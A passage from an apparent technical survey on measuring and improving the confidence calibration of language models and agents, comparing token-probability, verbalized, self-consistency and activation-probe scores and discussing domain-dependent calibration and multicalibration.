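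Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara warns that much of this drop came from the agent learning the base rate. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant forecast of 0.057 would have scored 0.054.

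Discrimination improved mostly between tasks. Over the first three steps, where the step number has almost no predictive value, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one variant's increase was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, started at 0.606 and ended between 0.585 and 0.661, with no significant improvement for any variant. The depth-matched changes were not significant either. These within-task comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they can't rule out a modest improvement.

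Training did change how early the agent could rank tasks. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. This added little for choosing whole tasks, because the untrained agent could already rank them after a few steps. If a user attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of attempts would succeed without training and 35% to 36% with it.

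In TextWorld, the trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was still at chance, at 0.506. Training raised AUROC by 0.07, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the untrained agent started at 0.476. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.517.

### Telling apart two attempts at the same task

Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. scored one attempt per task, so their AUROCs only compare attempts at different tasks. They can't show whether an assessor would recognize the better of two patches for the same bug. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this directly on newer models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review 2,180 finished pieces of code. Each wrong implementation was matched with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same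 request, which removes differences in task difficulty.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 0.15 higher for correct code than for wrong code. If acceptance counts as a confidence of 1 and rejection as 0, the AUROC is (1 + d)/2, where d is the difference between the two rates, so it is at most 0.575. Because the reviewers gave verdicts instead of probabilities, and half the code was correct by design, the experiment measures discrimination and not calibration.

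Suvarna and colleagues got a more encouraging result on terminal tasks. They had each model score the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, one at a time, then picked the attempt with the highest score. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, a random pick passes 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 85%. GLM-5.2's picks passed 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's own picks 54%. The two findings are compatible because the logs include the output of every command, which finished code does not. Choosing the best of 32 attempts also turns a modest ability to rank them into a sizable gain, an advantage that is absent when a model judges a single attempt.

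## Logit-based and black-box confidence compared

Most of the agents described so far stated their confidence as a number in their text. This is black-box confidence, a score obtained from generated text alone. Logit-based confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, which the network computes from raw numbers called logits. Researchers have disagreed for years about which kind is better calibrated, and their measurement methods may explain part of the disagreement.

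### Six scores for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote the novel Middlemarch, and it answers "George Eliot", which is right. Treat each word as one token. The model gave "George" a probability of 0.6 and then, having written "George", gave "Eliot" a probability of 0.9. The sequence probability is their product,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54,$$

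where $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the answer's tokens. Every extra token shrinks this number. A twenty-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at each token scores only 0.36. Length normalization removes the effect by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/L} = \sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73.$$

Perplexity, which some papers report instead, is one divided by this number. Others use the arithmetic mean, here 0.75.

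Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The evaluator shows the model the original question and the proposed answer, asks separately whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If "True" has probability 0.68 and "False" has 0.12, the score is $0.68/(0.68+0.12) = 0.85$. The implementation in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants of each word, such as the uppercase form and the form with a leading space, because the model spreads its probability over them.

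For verbalized confidence the model simply writes a number, say 0.9. There is a hybrid of the two kinds. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probability of each digit $d$ that could follow "0." in the stated number, and computes

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the model gave the digit 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, this score would be 0.88. It reflects some of the model's uncertainty between numbers, which the written 0.9 does not show.

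Self-consistency requires more answers. Say the evaluator asks ten times and gets "George Eliot" five times, "Mary Ann Evans" three times, and "George Sand" and "Jane Austen" once each. George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans's pen name, so eight of the ten answers name the same person. With $K$ answers $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$ and most common answer $\hat{a}$,

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = \hat{a}] = 0.8.$$

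A program that compares strings would miss the pen name and report 0.5.

Semantic entropy uses the same ten answers but takes all the groups into account. The evaluator sorts the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other, and computes the entropy of the group shares $q_j$:

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j = -(0.8\ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.64.$$

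Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Without sorting the answers by meaning, the entropy here would be 1.17, and most of the difference comes from the pen name. Because low entropy means high confidence and entropy can exceed 1, semantic entropy must be mapped to a probability before its ECE can be computed.

| Score | Value in the example | Access needed | Calls beyond the one that wrote the answer |
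|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.54 | Token probabilities | None |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.73 | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | 0.85 | Token probabilities | One, for a single token |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.9 | Text | None if asked along with the answer, otherwise one |
| Self-consistency | 0.8 | Text | Nine |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 (0 is full agreement) | Text | Nine, plus comparisons of meaning |
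| Activation probe | | Internal activations | None, but it needs labelled trials |

The last row is a third kind of score, which comes from a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict success from a network's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Getting this score requires the model's weights or a provider willing to compute it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that companies selling access to the strongest models often withhold even token probabilities.

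The overhead listed in the last column is greater for an agent. Nine more calls become nine more attempts at the whole task, each with its own tool use, and two software patches are much harder to compare than two names.

### The chance of a wording

The 0.54 in the example is the probability that the model writes exactly "George Eliot". If "Mary", "Ann" and "Evans" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99, the sequence probability of the other right answer is 0.29. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all right wordings. The chance that the model answers correctly is

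$$\sum_{y \in \mathcal{A}} P(y \mid x) = 0.54 + 0.29 = 0.83,$$

which neither answer's own probability reveals. Length normalization doesn't recover it either, since it gives 0.73 for one name and 0.66 for the other. The opposite error is also possible. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may write it with a probability of 0.99, always in the same words.

A token probability is a prediction about text. It can also be a calibrated prediction of correctness, if answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, but its definition doesn't guarantee this.

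Multiple-choice tests nearly eliminate the problem of wording, because each option has one letter. The evaluator reads the probabilities of the four letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the largest as the confidence. Terranova and colleagues tried this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. Of the scores they compared, the letter probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages were the worst. Some stated percentages were below 25% on questions with four options, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

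When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let instruction-tuned models answer freely, mean token probability was no longer better calibrated than verbal hedges such as "probably". Both were poorly calibrated. Mean token probability had an ECE of 0.537, and the hedges, converted to numbers using human ratings, had an ECE of 0.490.

Whether length normalization helps also has to be tested. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares confidence scores based on summed and averaged log-probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Averaging worsened the Brier score from 0.228 to 0.269 for the small model Phi-2, but improved it from 0.582 to 0.427 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Asking the True/False question gave better Brier scores than either method for both models, though DeepSeek's best result, 0.360, was worse than assigning every answer a confidence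 of 0.5.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same trials and changes only the confidence score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, express this as an alignment rule that the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer to the same question.

The rule is easy to break by accident, because asking for confidence can change the answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, gave four sets of contest mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3.2. Its mean accuracy was 57.5% with an ordinary prompt and between 44.9% and 51.5% with three prompts that also requested confidence. Comparing token probabilities from the ordinary prompt with confidence stated under the other three would therefore compare different trials. The evaluator can avoid this by taking both scores from one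 response, or by fixing the answer and then asking for confidence in it.

The grading rule also affects the comparison. Kim and Kang mainly marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match instead lowered mean accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of their datasets. This change alone shifted the ECE difference between the two scores by 0.181 when they read token probabilities after a bare question, but by only 0.005 when they read them after the prompt that had produced the answer.

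Token-probability scores and stated confidence should either both be recalibrated on the same held-out trials or both be left raw. A geometric mean of token probabilities isn't designed to estimate the probability of success, so its raw ECE may be a poor measure of its usefulness. But recalibrating only the token score would give it an advantage from labelled data that the stated confidence lacks. Comparing recalibrated scores is the better test for someone who has labels and intends to use them, while comparing raw scores suits someone who doesn't.

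A comparison should report ranking and calibration separately, because the method that does best on one may not do best on the other. Even two measures of ranking can disagree, at least on a small sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence had the lowest average risk along the risk-coverage curve, at 0.30, compared with 0.44 for self-consistency. All the differences were within wide confidence intervals. On 50 contest mathematics problems, the study's program could extract a stated confidence for only three, so a comparison should also report how many answers each score covers.

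The test set may not have the success rate that the reader assumes. Qwen2.5-14B solved 80% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its mean token probability was overconfident throughout, so its ECE on the whole set couldn't exceed 0.20. Li and colleagues report 0.449, but they computed ECE on repeated subsamples, which must have contained a much larger share of wrong answers, probably about half. Their figures can rank methods within the study but aren't comparable with ECEs from other papers.

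### The same answer in three contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it. An evaluator can place any text before a finished answer, run the model over both, and read off the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang used this method to measure how much the choice of preceding text matters.

They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, which makes 20 combinations of model and dataset, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each. Each model gave its best guess after the label "Guess:" and then a probability that the guess was right. From then on the answer, the stated confidence and the label stayed fixed. Kim and Kang read the length-normalized probability of the answer in three contexts:

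| Score and context | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score after the prompt that had produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Verbalized confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The AUROC results reverse the conclusion. The token score ranked answers much worse than stated confidence did after a bare question, but better after the original prompt. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the change of context had reordered the answers, which recalibration doesn't do.

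Average ECE appears unchanged because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. For each combination, Kim and Kang took the difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token score. This difference averaged 0.304 in absolute value after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed it by 0.287 on average. The switch changed which score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all 8 the confidence intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. It also changed which score had the better AUROC in 8 combinations by the same standard, and in 5 more by the point estimates alone.

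The mean scores explain why neither context had the lower ECE in every case. A token score averaging 0.149 is usually too low, and one averaging 0.732 is usually too high. If a model is right 30% of the time, the low mean differs from its accuracy by about 0.15 and the high mean by about 0.43. If it is right 70% of the time, the differences are about 0.55 and 0.03. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%. Two studies that read token scores in the same context could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used hard questions and the other used easy ones.

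Kim and Kang then changed the prompt piece by piece. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and its mean from 0.185 to 0.562. Adding the request for a probability didn't improve the AUROC any further. They don't attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt, but wording is a likely reason. After a bare question, a chat model may begin a full sentence, so "George Eliot" is an improbable opening even when the model would name the right author. An instruction to be brief rules out most other openings. Results on the multiple-choice versions of SciQ and MMLU, where the prompts asked for a single letter in every context, support this explanation. The ECE shift there was 0.057 or less for four of the five models, though Qwen3.5-9B had shifts of 0.148 and 0.343.

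The shift was at least as big in larger models (Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Ministral-3-14B). It was smaller in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. These results are all for short English answers given without reasoning.

The two contexts still differed after recalibration within each. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, and got a Brier score of 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying the function fitted in one context to the other made the Brier score worse than using a function fitted in the same context, by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. Someone who changes an agent's prompt should therefore refit its recalibration.

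If a model's token score is used to decide whether to release its own answer, the natural choice is to compute the score under the prompt that produced the answer. A reviewer that scores answers from elsewhere needs its own threshold. When scored under the original prompt, answers produced under that prompt averaged 0.187 higher than the same model's answers to the same questions under another prompt.

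### Stated confidence depends on wording too

Kim and Kang also inserted answers they had chosen and let the models write only the probability. TriviaQA lists several forms of each answer that count as correct. The models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. The main form was also the one the models tended to use in their own answers.

Right answers received only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones taken from other models. Both answers received the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang represented the right answer by that first alternative, the wrong answers received slightly more confidence. The models gave high confidence to the sort of answer that would fit the question, but not to every answer, since the right answer to a different question received only 0.18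 on average.

When a model had answered a question wrongly, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the correct one. This is relevant to agents that check one another's work.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the model's answers. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was better than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better on less common questions. Kim and Kang's review of the three papers' methods shows that they compared different things, so their results do not answer the same question.

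Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers and counted how often each came up. They appear to have sampled without asking for confidence. Xiong and colleagues also sampled, but their prompt asked for confidence along with the answer. Only Ni and colleagues read token probabilities, and their prompt also asked the model how certain it was.

Kim and Kang showed that the choice of context, which many readers would overlook, can reverse the result even when the model, question and answer are fixed. This doesn't establish that the context effect caused the disagreement between the three papers. Kim and Kang measured the effect for token probabilities, which two of the papers didn't use, and they didn't rerun the old experiments. The three papers also differed in other ways. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies, and the full context was stated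 for 11 of them. Six of those used a prompt without a request for confidence, and five used a prompt with one.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer, and this changes what the answer's token probabilities mean. Write $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The chance of the answer over everything the model might have reasoned is

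$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose 60% of the possible chains conclude that a length is 2 inches and 40% that it is 3, and each chain then reports its own conclusion with a probability of 0.99. An evaluator who sees only one chain will read 0.99 whichever conclusion it reached. This probability reflects how reliably the model copies the chain's conclusion into its answer. Self-consistency estimates the left-hand side of the formula, which is about 0.6 for the answer "2 inches".

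In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL on four datasets of questions about images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in "3 inches" rose as its reasoning settled on that number. Agreement among ten answers remained reliable for this ranking, and reasoning often improved it.

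One response is to ignore the final answer and score the reasoning, as *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends, but such scores may largely reflect the length of the reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this on 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It examined DeepConf, a popular method that measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores the chain by its lowest average. In separating right from wrong answers to the same problem, DeepConf had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ranking the chains from shortest to longest, without using probabilities, gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the DeepConf score that length explained, its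 AUROC fell to about chance, at 0.486 and 0.520.

This is partly because confidence drifts slowly along a chain, so a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. Within single MATH-500 chains, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as Mallappa extended the portion examined from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which keeps the values but removes the drift. The comparison used one very small model and only the 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems that the model answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, so Mallappa could have missed a modest signal beyond length.

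Li and colleagues found a similar effect in an existing method that multiplies the probabilities of the reasoning tokens most relevant to the answer. When they replaced each probability with a constant, so that only the number of selected tokens could affect the score, calibration generally improved. A token score can therefore have a respectable ECE for reasons that have little to do with the probabilities in it, so token count should be one of the baselines.

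Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, provide the broadest comparison of the kinds of score. They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions, for 36 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
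| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Whole-response token probability, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Activation probe trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The raw scores in the top three rows rank answers about equally badly. Probabilities of the final answer alone are the worst calibrated, as expected from the argument about copied conclusions.

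The recalibrated row uses no correctness labels. Zollo and colleagues had each model answer 400 questions twice and recorded only whether the two answers agreed. They then fitted an isotonic function from token probability to the rate of agreement. This cut ECE by about two thirds. AUROC fell very slightly because answers on the same step of the function become ties. Comparing this row with verbalized confidence doesn't show that token probabilities are better, because verbalized confidence was not recalibrated and might have improved as much with the same treatment.

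Self-consistency leads in AUROC by a wide margin, but it takes a hundred times as much compute as a single response. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested confidence estimates using only a few samples. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence across the responses that gave the most common answer. They also tested an equally weighted average of stated confidence and self-consistency.

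| AUROC | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 2 samples | Self-consistency, 2 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Stated, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.794 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.755 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

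With two samples, self-consistency can only be 1 if they agree or 0.5 if they disagree, so most pairs of a right and a wrong answer are likely to be ties. Stated confidence can break those ties, which probably explains much of the jump in the combined column. The combined score with two samples beat either score alone with eight.

Del and colleagues conclude that self-consistency doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds on average, but with eight samples self-consistency was ahead on 4 of the 17 tasks: law, physics, engineering and the AIME mathematics contest. On law the difference was large, with an AUROC of 0.668 against 0.594. They report only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration, so their results don't show which score is better calibrated.

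*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that combining repeated samples usually works better than using a single stated confidence, but it made some calibration scores worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The models answered nearly every CoQA question correctly, so a few stray answers among the samples were enough to push confidence below accuracy.

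### Scores read from an agent's activations

All of those comparisons use single questions. For agents, Lin and colleagues found across four models that stated confidence doesn't consistently beat a simple count of steps. The model's internal signals are a natural next thing to examine.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tests this on agents that write Bash commands (200 tasks), SQL queries (1,014 tasks) and Python functions (971 tasks). The agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and had at most 10 turns per task. Programs graded the results.

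The more successful of its two activation methods works as follows. At the end of each action, just before the environment runs it, the method takes the activation vector $a_t$ from the model's last layer. It averages these vectors over the set of actions $\mathcal{T}$, leaving out the final "submit":

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} a_t.$$

The first activation method averages the agent's activations and compresses the average to 64 numbers $u$. A logistic regression turns these into a probability of success, $\sigma(w^\top u + b)$, which is then recalibrated with Platt scaling. The second activation method summarizes how far the activations move from step to step. The token score is the mean probability of all the tokens the agent wrote, also mapped to a probability of success by logistic regression. Another baseline is a classifier trained on the pattern of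 token probabilities over the trajectory. The researchers fitted every method on the same training tasks and tested it on the same held-out tasks, so the comparison meets the condition on recalibration.

An activation method had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings. This table compares the action probe with the recalibrated token score. The constant-forecast column shows the Brier score from using the agent's success rate as the forecast for every task.

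| Setting | Success rate | AUROC, token | AUROC, probe | ECE, token | ECE, probe | Brier, constant | Brier, token | Brier, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.814 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.162 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.842 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.144 |
| Qwen-14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.711 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.216 |
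| Qwen-7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.704 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
| Qwen-7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.837 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.220 | 0.197 | 0.151 |
| Qwen-7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.718 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.214 |
| DeepSeek, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.650 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.788 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.187 |
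| DeepSeek, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.784 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.229 | 0.230 | 0.179 |

ECE alone makes the token score look stronger than it is. The token score had the lowest ECE of the four methods in four of the nine settings, more than any other. Its lowest ECE was 0.002, for DeepSeek on Python, but its AUROC there was 0.520, and its Brier score of 0.230 was no better than the constant forecast's 0.229. In that setting, the token score had become nearly a constant forecast, as GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence did after Platt scaling.

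The near-constant forecast had an ECE of only 0.002 because the researchers divided the tasks so that each held-out part had about the same success rate as its training part. The probe had a higher ECE on the same tasks, 0.040, but is still the better choice for deciding which attempts to trust.

The margins are less certain on Bash. DeepSeek solved only 45 of about 200 tasks, so its AUROCs are uncertain by roughly ±0.09. That was also the only setting where the other activation method beat the action probe, 0.727 to 0.650. Each task was attempted only once, so the probe may be detecting hard tasks rather than failing attempts.

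Activations also gave better results in a second experiment, on deciding when to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict whether a question requires a tool. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, the agent answered 90.4% of the tasks correctly with the probe, 87.1% when the model was asked directly whether it needed a tool, and 85.6% when the decision used the probability that its first token would begin a tool call. Stated confidence gave little control over the number of calls, because many of the stated numbers were identical and three different thresholds produced the same behavior.

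Neither experiment compares activations with self-consistency, and the Bash, SQL and Python study also leaves out stated confidence. On single questions, Zollo and colleagues' labelled probe had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.635 for stated confidence and 0.836 for confidence estimated from 100 samples. It is unknown whether the same order holds for agents.

It is also unclear how much a probe's performance depends on the agent's own activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* concludes that activations contain information about success that output probabilities lack. But the trajectory's text, including its commands and error messages, also contains such information, and a probe may only be picking that up from the activations. Zollo and colleagues trained one probe on a reasoning model's own activations, using agreement between repeated answers instead of labels, and another on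 the activations of a different model, Gemma-3-4B, as it read the same question and response. The AUROCs were 0.708 and 0.705. If that result carried over to agents, developers could build an equally good confidence score for a closed model by having a small open model read its trajectories.

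## What it means to be calibrated across domains

A domain is a set of tasks defined in advance by subject, tools, answer format and grading method. An agent may be calibrated in one domain, such as fixing software, and badly miscalibrated in another, such as answering factual questions. "Calibrated across domains" can therefore mean at least three things. Pooled calibration means that confidence matches the success rate when all the tasks are mixed together. Per-domain calibration means that confidence matches the success rate within every domain. Transferable recalibration means that a correction fitted on labelled trials from some domains still works in a domain not used in the fitting.

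### Errors that cancel

Suppose an agent attempts 200 coding tasks and 200 question-answering tasks, and reports a confidence of 0.70 on every one. It succeeds on 110 of the coding tasks (0.55) and 170 of the question-answering tasks (0.85). Overall it succeeds on 280 of 400 tasks (0.70), so the pooled ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 0.15 too high for coding and 0.15 too low for question answering. If the tasks are independent, the standard errors of the two success rates are about 0.035 and 0.025, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

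The zero also depends on the mix of tasks. If a share $w$ of the tasks are coding tasks, the overconfidence gap is

$$0.70 - \big[0.55w + 0.85(1-w)\big] = 0.30w - 0.15,$$

which is zero only when $w$ is one half. A company that uses the agent only for code faces the full gap of 0.15.

Per-domain calibration does imply pooled calibration, whatever the mix. With $D$ for the domain,

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = \sum_d P(D=d \mid C=c)\,P(Y=1 \mid C=c, D=d) = c.$$

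If the evaluator uses the same bins everywhere, the triangle inequality also gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\,\text{ECE}_d,$$

where $n_d$ is the number of trials in domain $d$. A pooled ECE is therefore a lower bound on the average error within domains. In the example the two sides are 0 and 0.15.

A model can be overconfident in one domain and underconfident in another. In *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, the confidence of a model called Jev was 38.6 points above its accuracy on emotion recognition and 29.0 points below it on workflow decisions. *MMDM* computes ECE within each category, then averages the results weighted by the number of questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) instead gives each domain equal weight, because easy domains would otherwise dominate the average and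 hide poor calibration in hard ones.

Recalibrating on one domain can increase the error in another. A correction fitted on the coding tasks maps 0.70 to 0.55. The same correction leaves an error of 0.30 on question answering, twice the original error. A correction fitted on all 400 tasks leaves 0.70 unchanged. No function of the confidence score alone can fix both domains, because the agent reports the same number in each. The correction would have to use the domain or some other information about the task or trajectory.

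### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) generalizes per-domain calibration. The motivation was fairness, since a lender's repayment predictions can be right on average for a disadvantaged community and still be far too low for the members who would repay their loans.

Let $x_i$ be the prediction for case $i$ and $p_i^*$ its true probability of success. For a set of cases $S$ and a value $v$, let $S_v$ be the cases in $S$ with prediction $v$. The predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if

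$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[p_i^*] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every $v$, apart from a small fraction of cases in very small groups $S_v$. Multicalibration extends this condition to a whole family of sets $\mathcal{C}$: an $\alpha$-multicalibrated predictor meets it on each of them. For the 400 tasks, with coding and question answering as the family, the smallest possible $\alpha$ is 0.15.

The sets may overlap. One task can belong to "written in Python", "needs the web" and "graded by unit tests" at once, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single way to divide the tasks. But the family can't include every possible set, because if each task were a set of its own, multicalibration would require nearly perfect knowledge of each task's chance of success. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require each set to hold at least a share $\gamma$ of all cases.

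Their algorithm looks for a set and a value where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations. The number of labelled examples it needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of sets. Halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest set multiplies it by about 2.8. The correction can turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error is less than $6\alpha$ higher.

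Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Their version requires the average squared gap in a group to be below $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the data, so smaller groups are allowed larger gaps. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit on the root-mean-square gap is about 0.14 for a domain that makes up half the data and 0.45 for one that makes up 5%. An evaluator who cares equally about every domain should apply the same tolerance to all of them.

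Overfitting is also a risk in small groups, since few examples may share both a group and a confidence value. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting together all the predictions in a group that lie below (or above) a given value.

Like the constant forecaster, an agent that reported 0.55 on every coding task and 0.85 on every question would satisfy the definition with $\alpha = 0$, but its reports wouldn't distinguish good patches from bad ones.

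### How the success rate moves ECE

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a simple bound on calibration error, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{ECE} \ge \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[C]\,\big|.$$

The right side is the absolute value of the overconfidence gap. If an agent reports 0.8 on every task, moving it from tasks it solves 80% of the time to tasks it solves 30% of the time raises its ECE from 0 to 0.50, though the agent hasn't changed. Real models come close to this. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average, and on a question set with four levels of difficulty, their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

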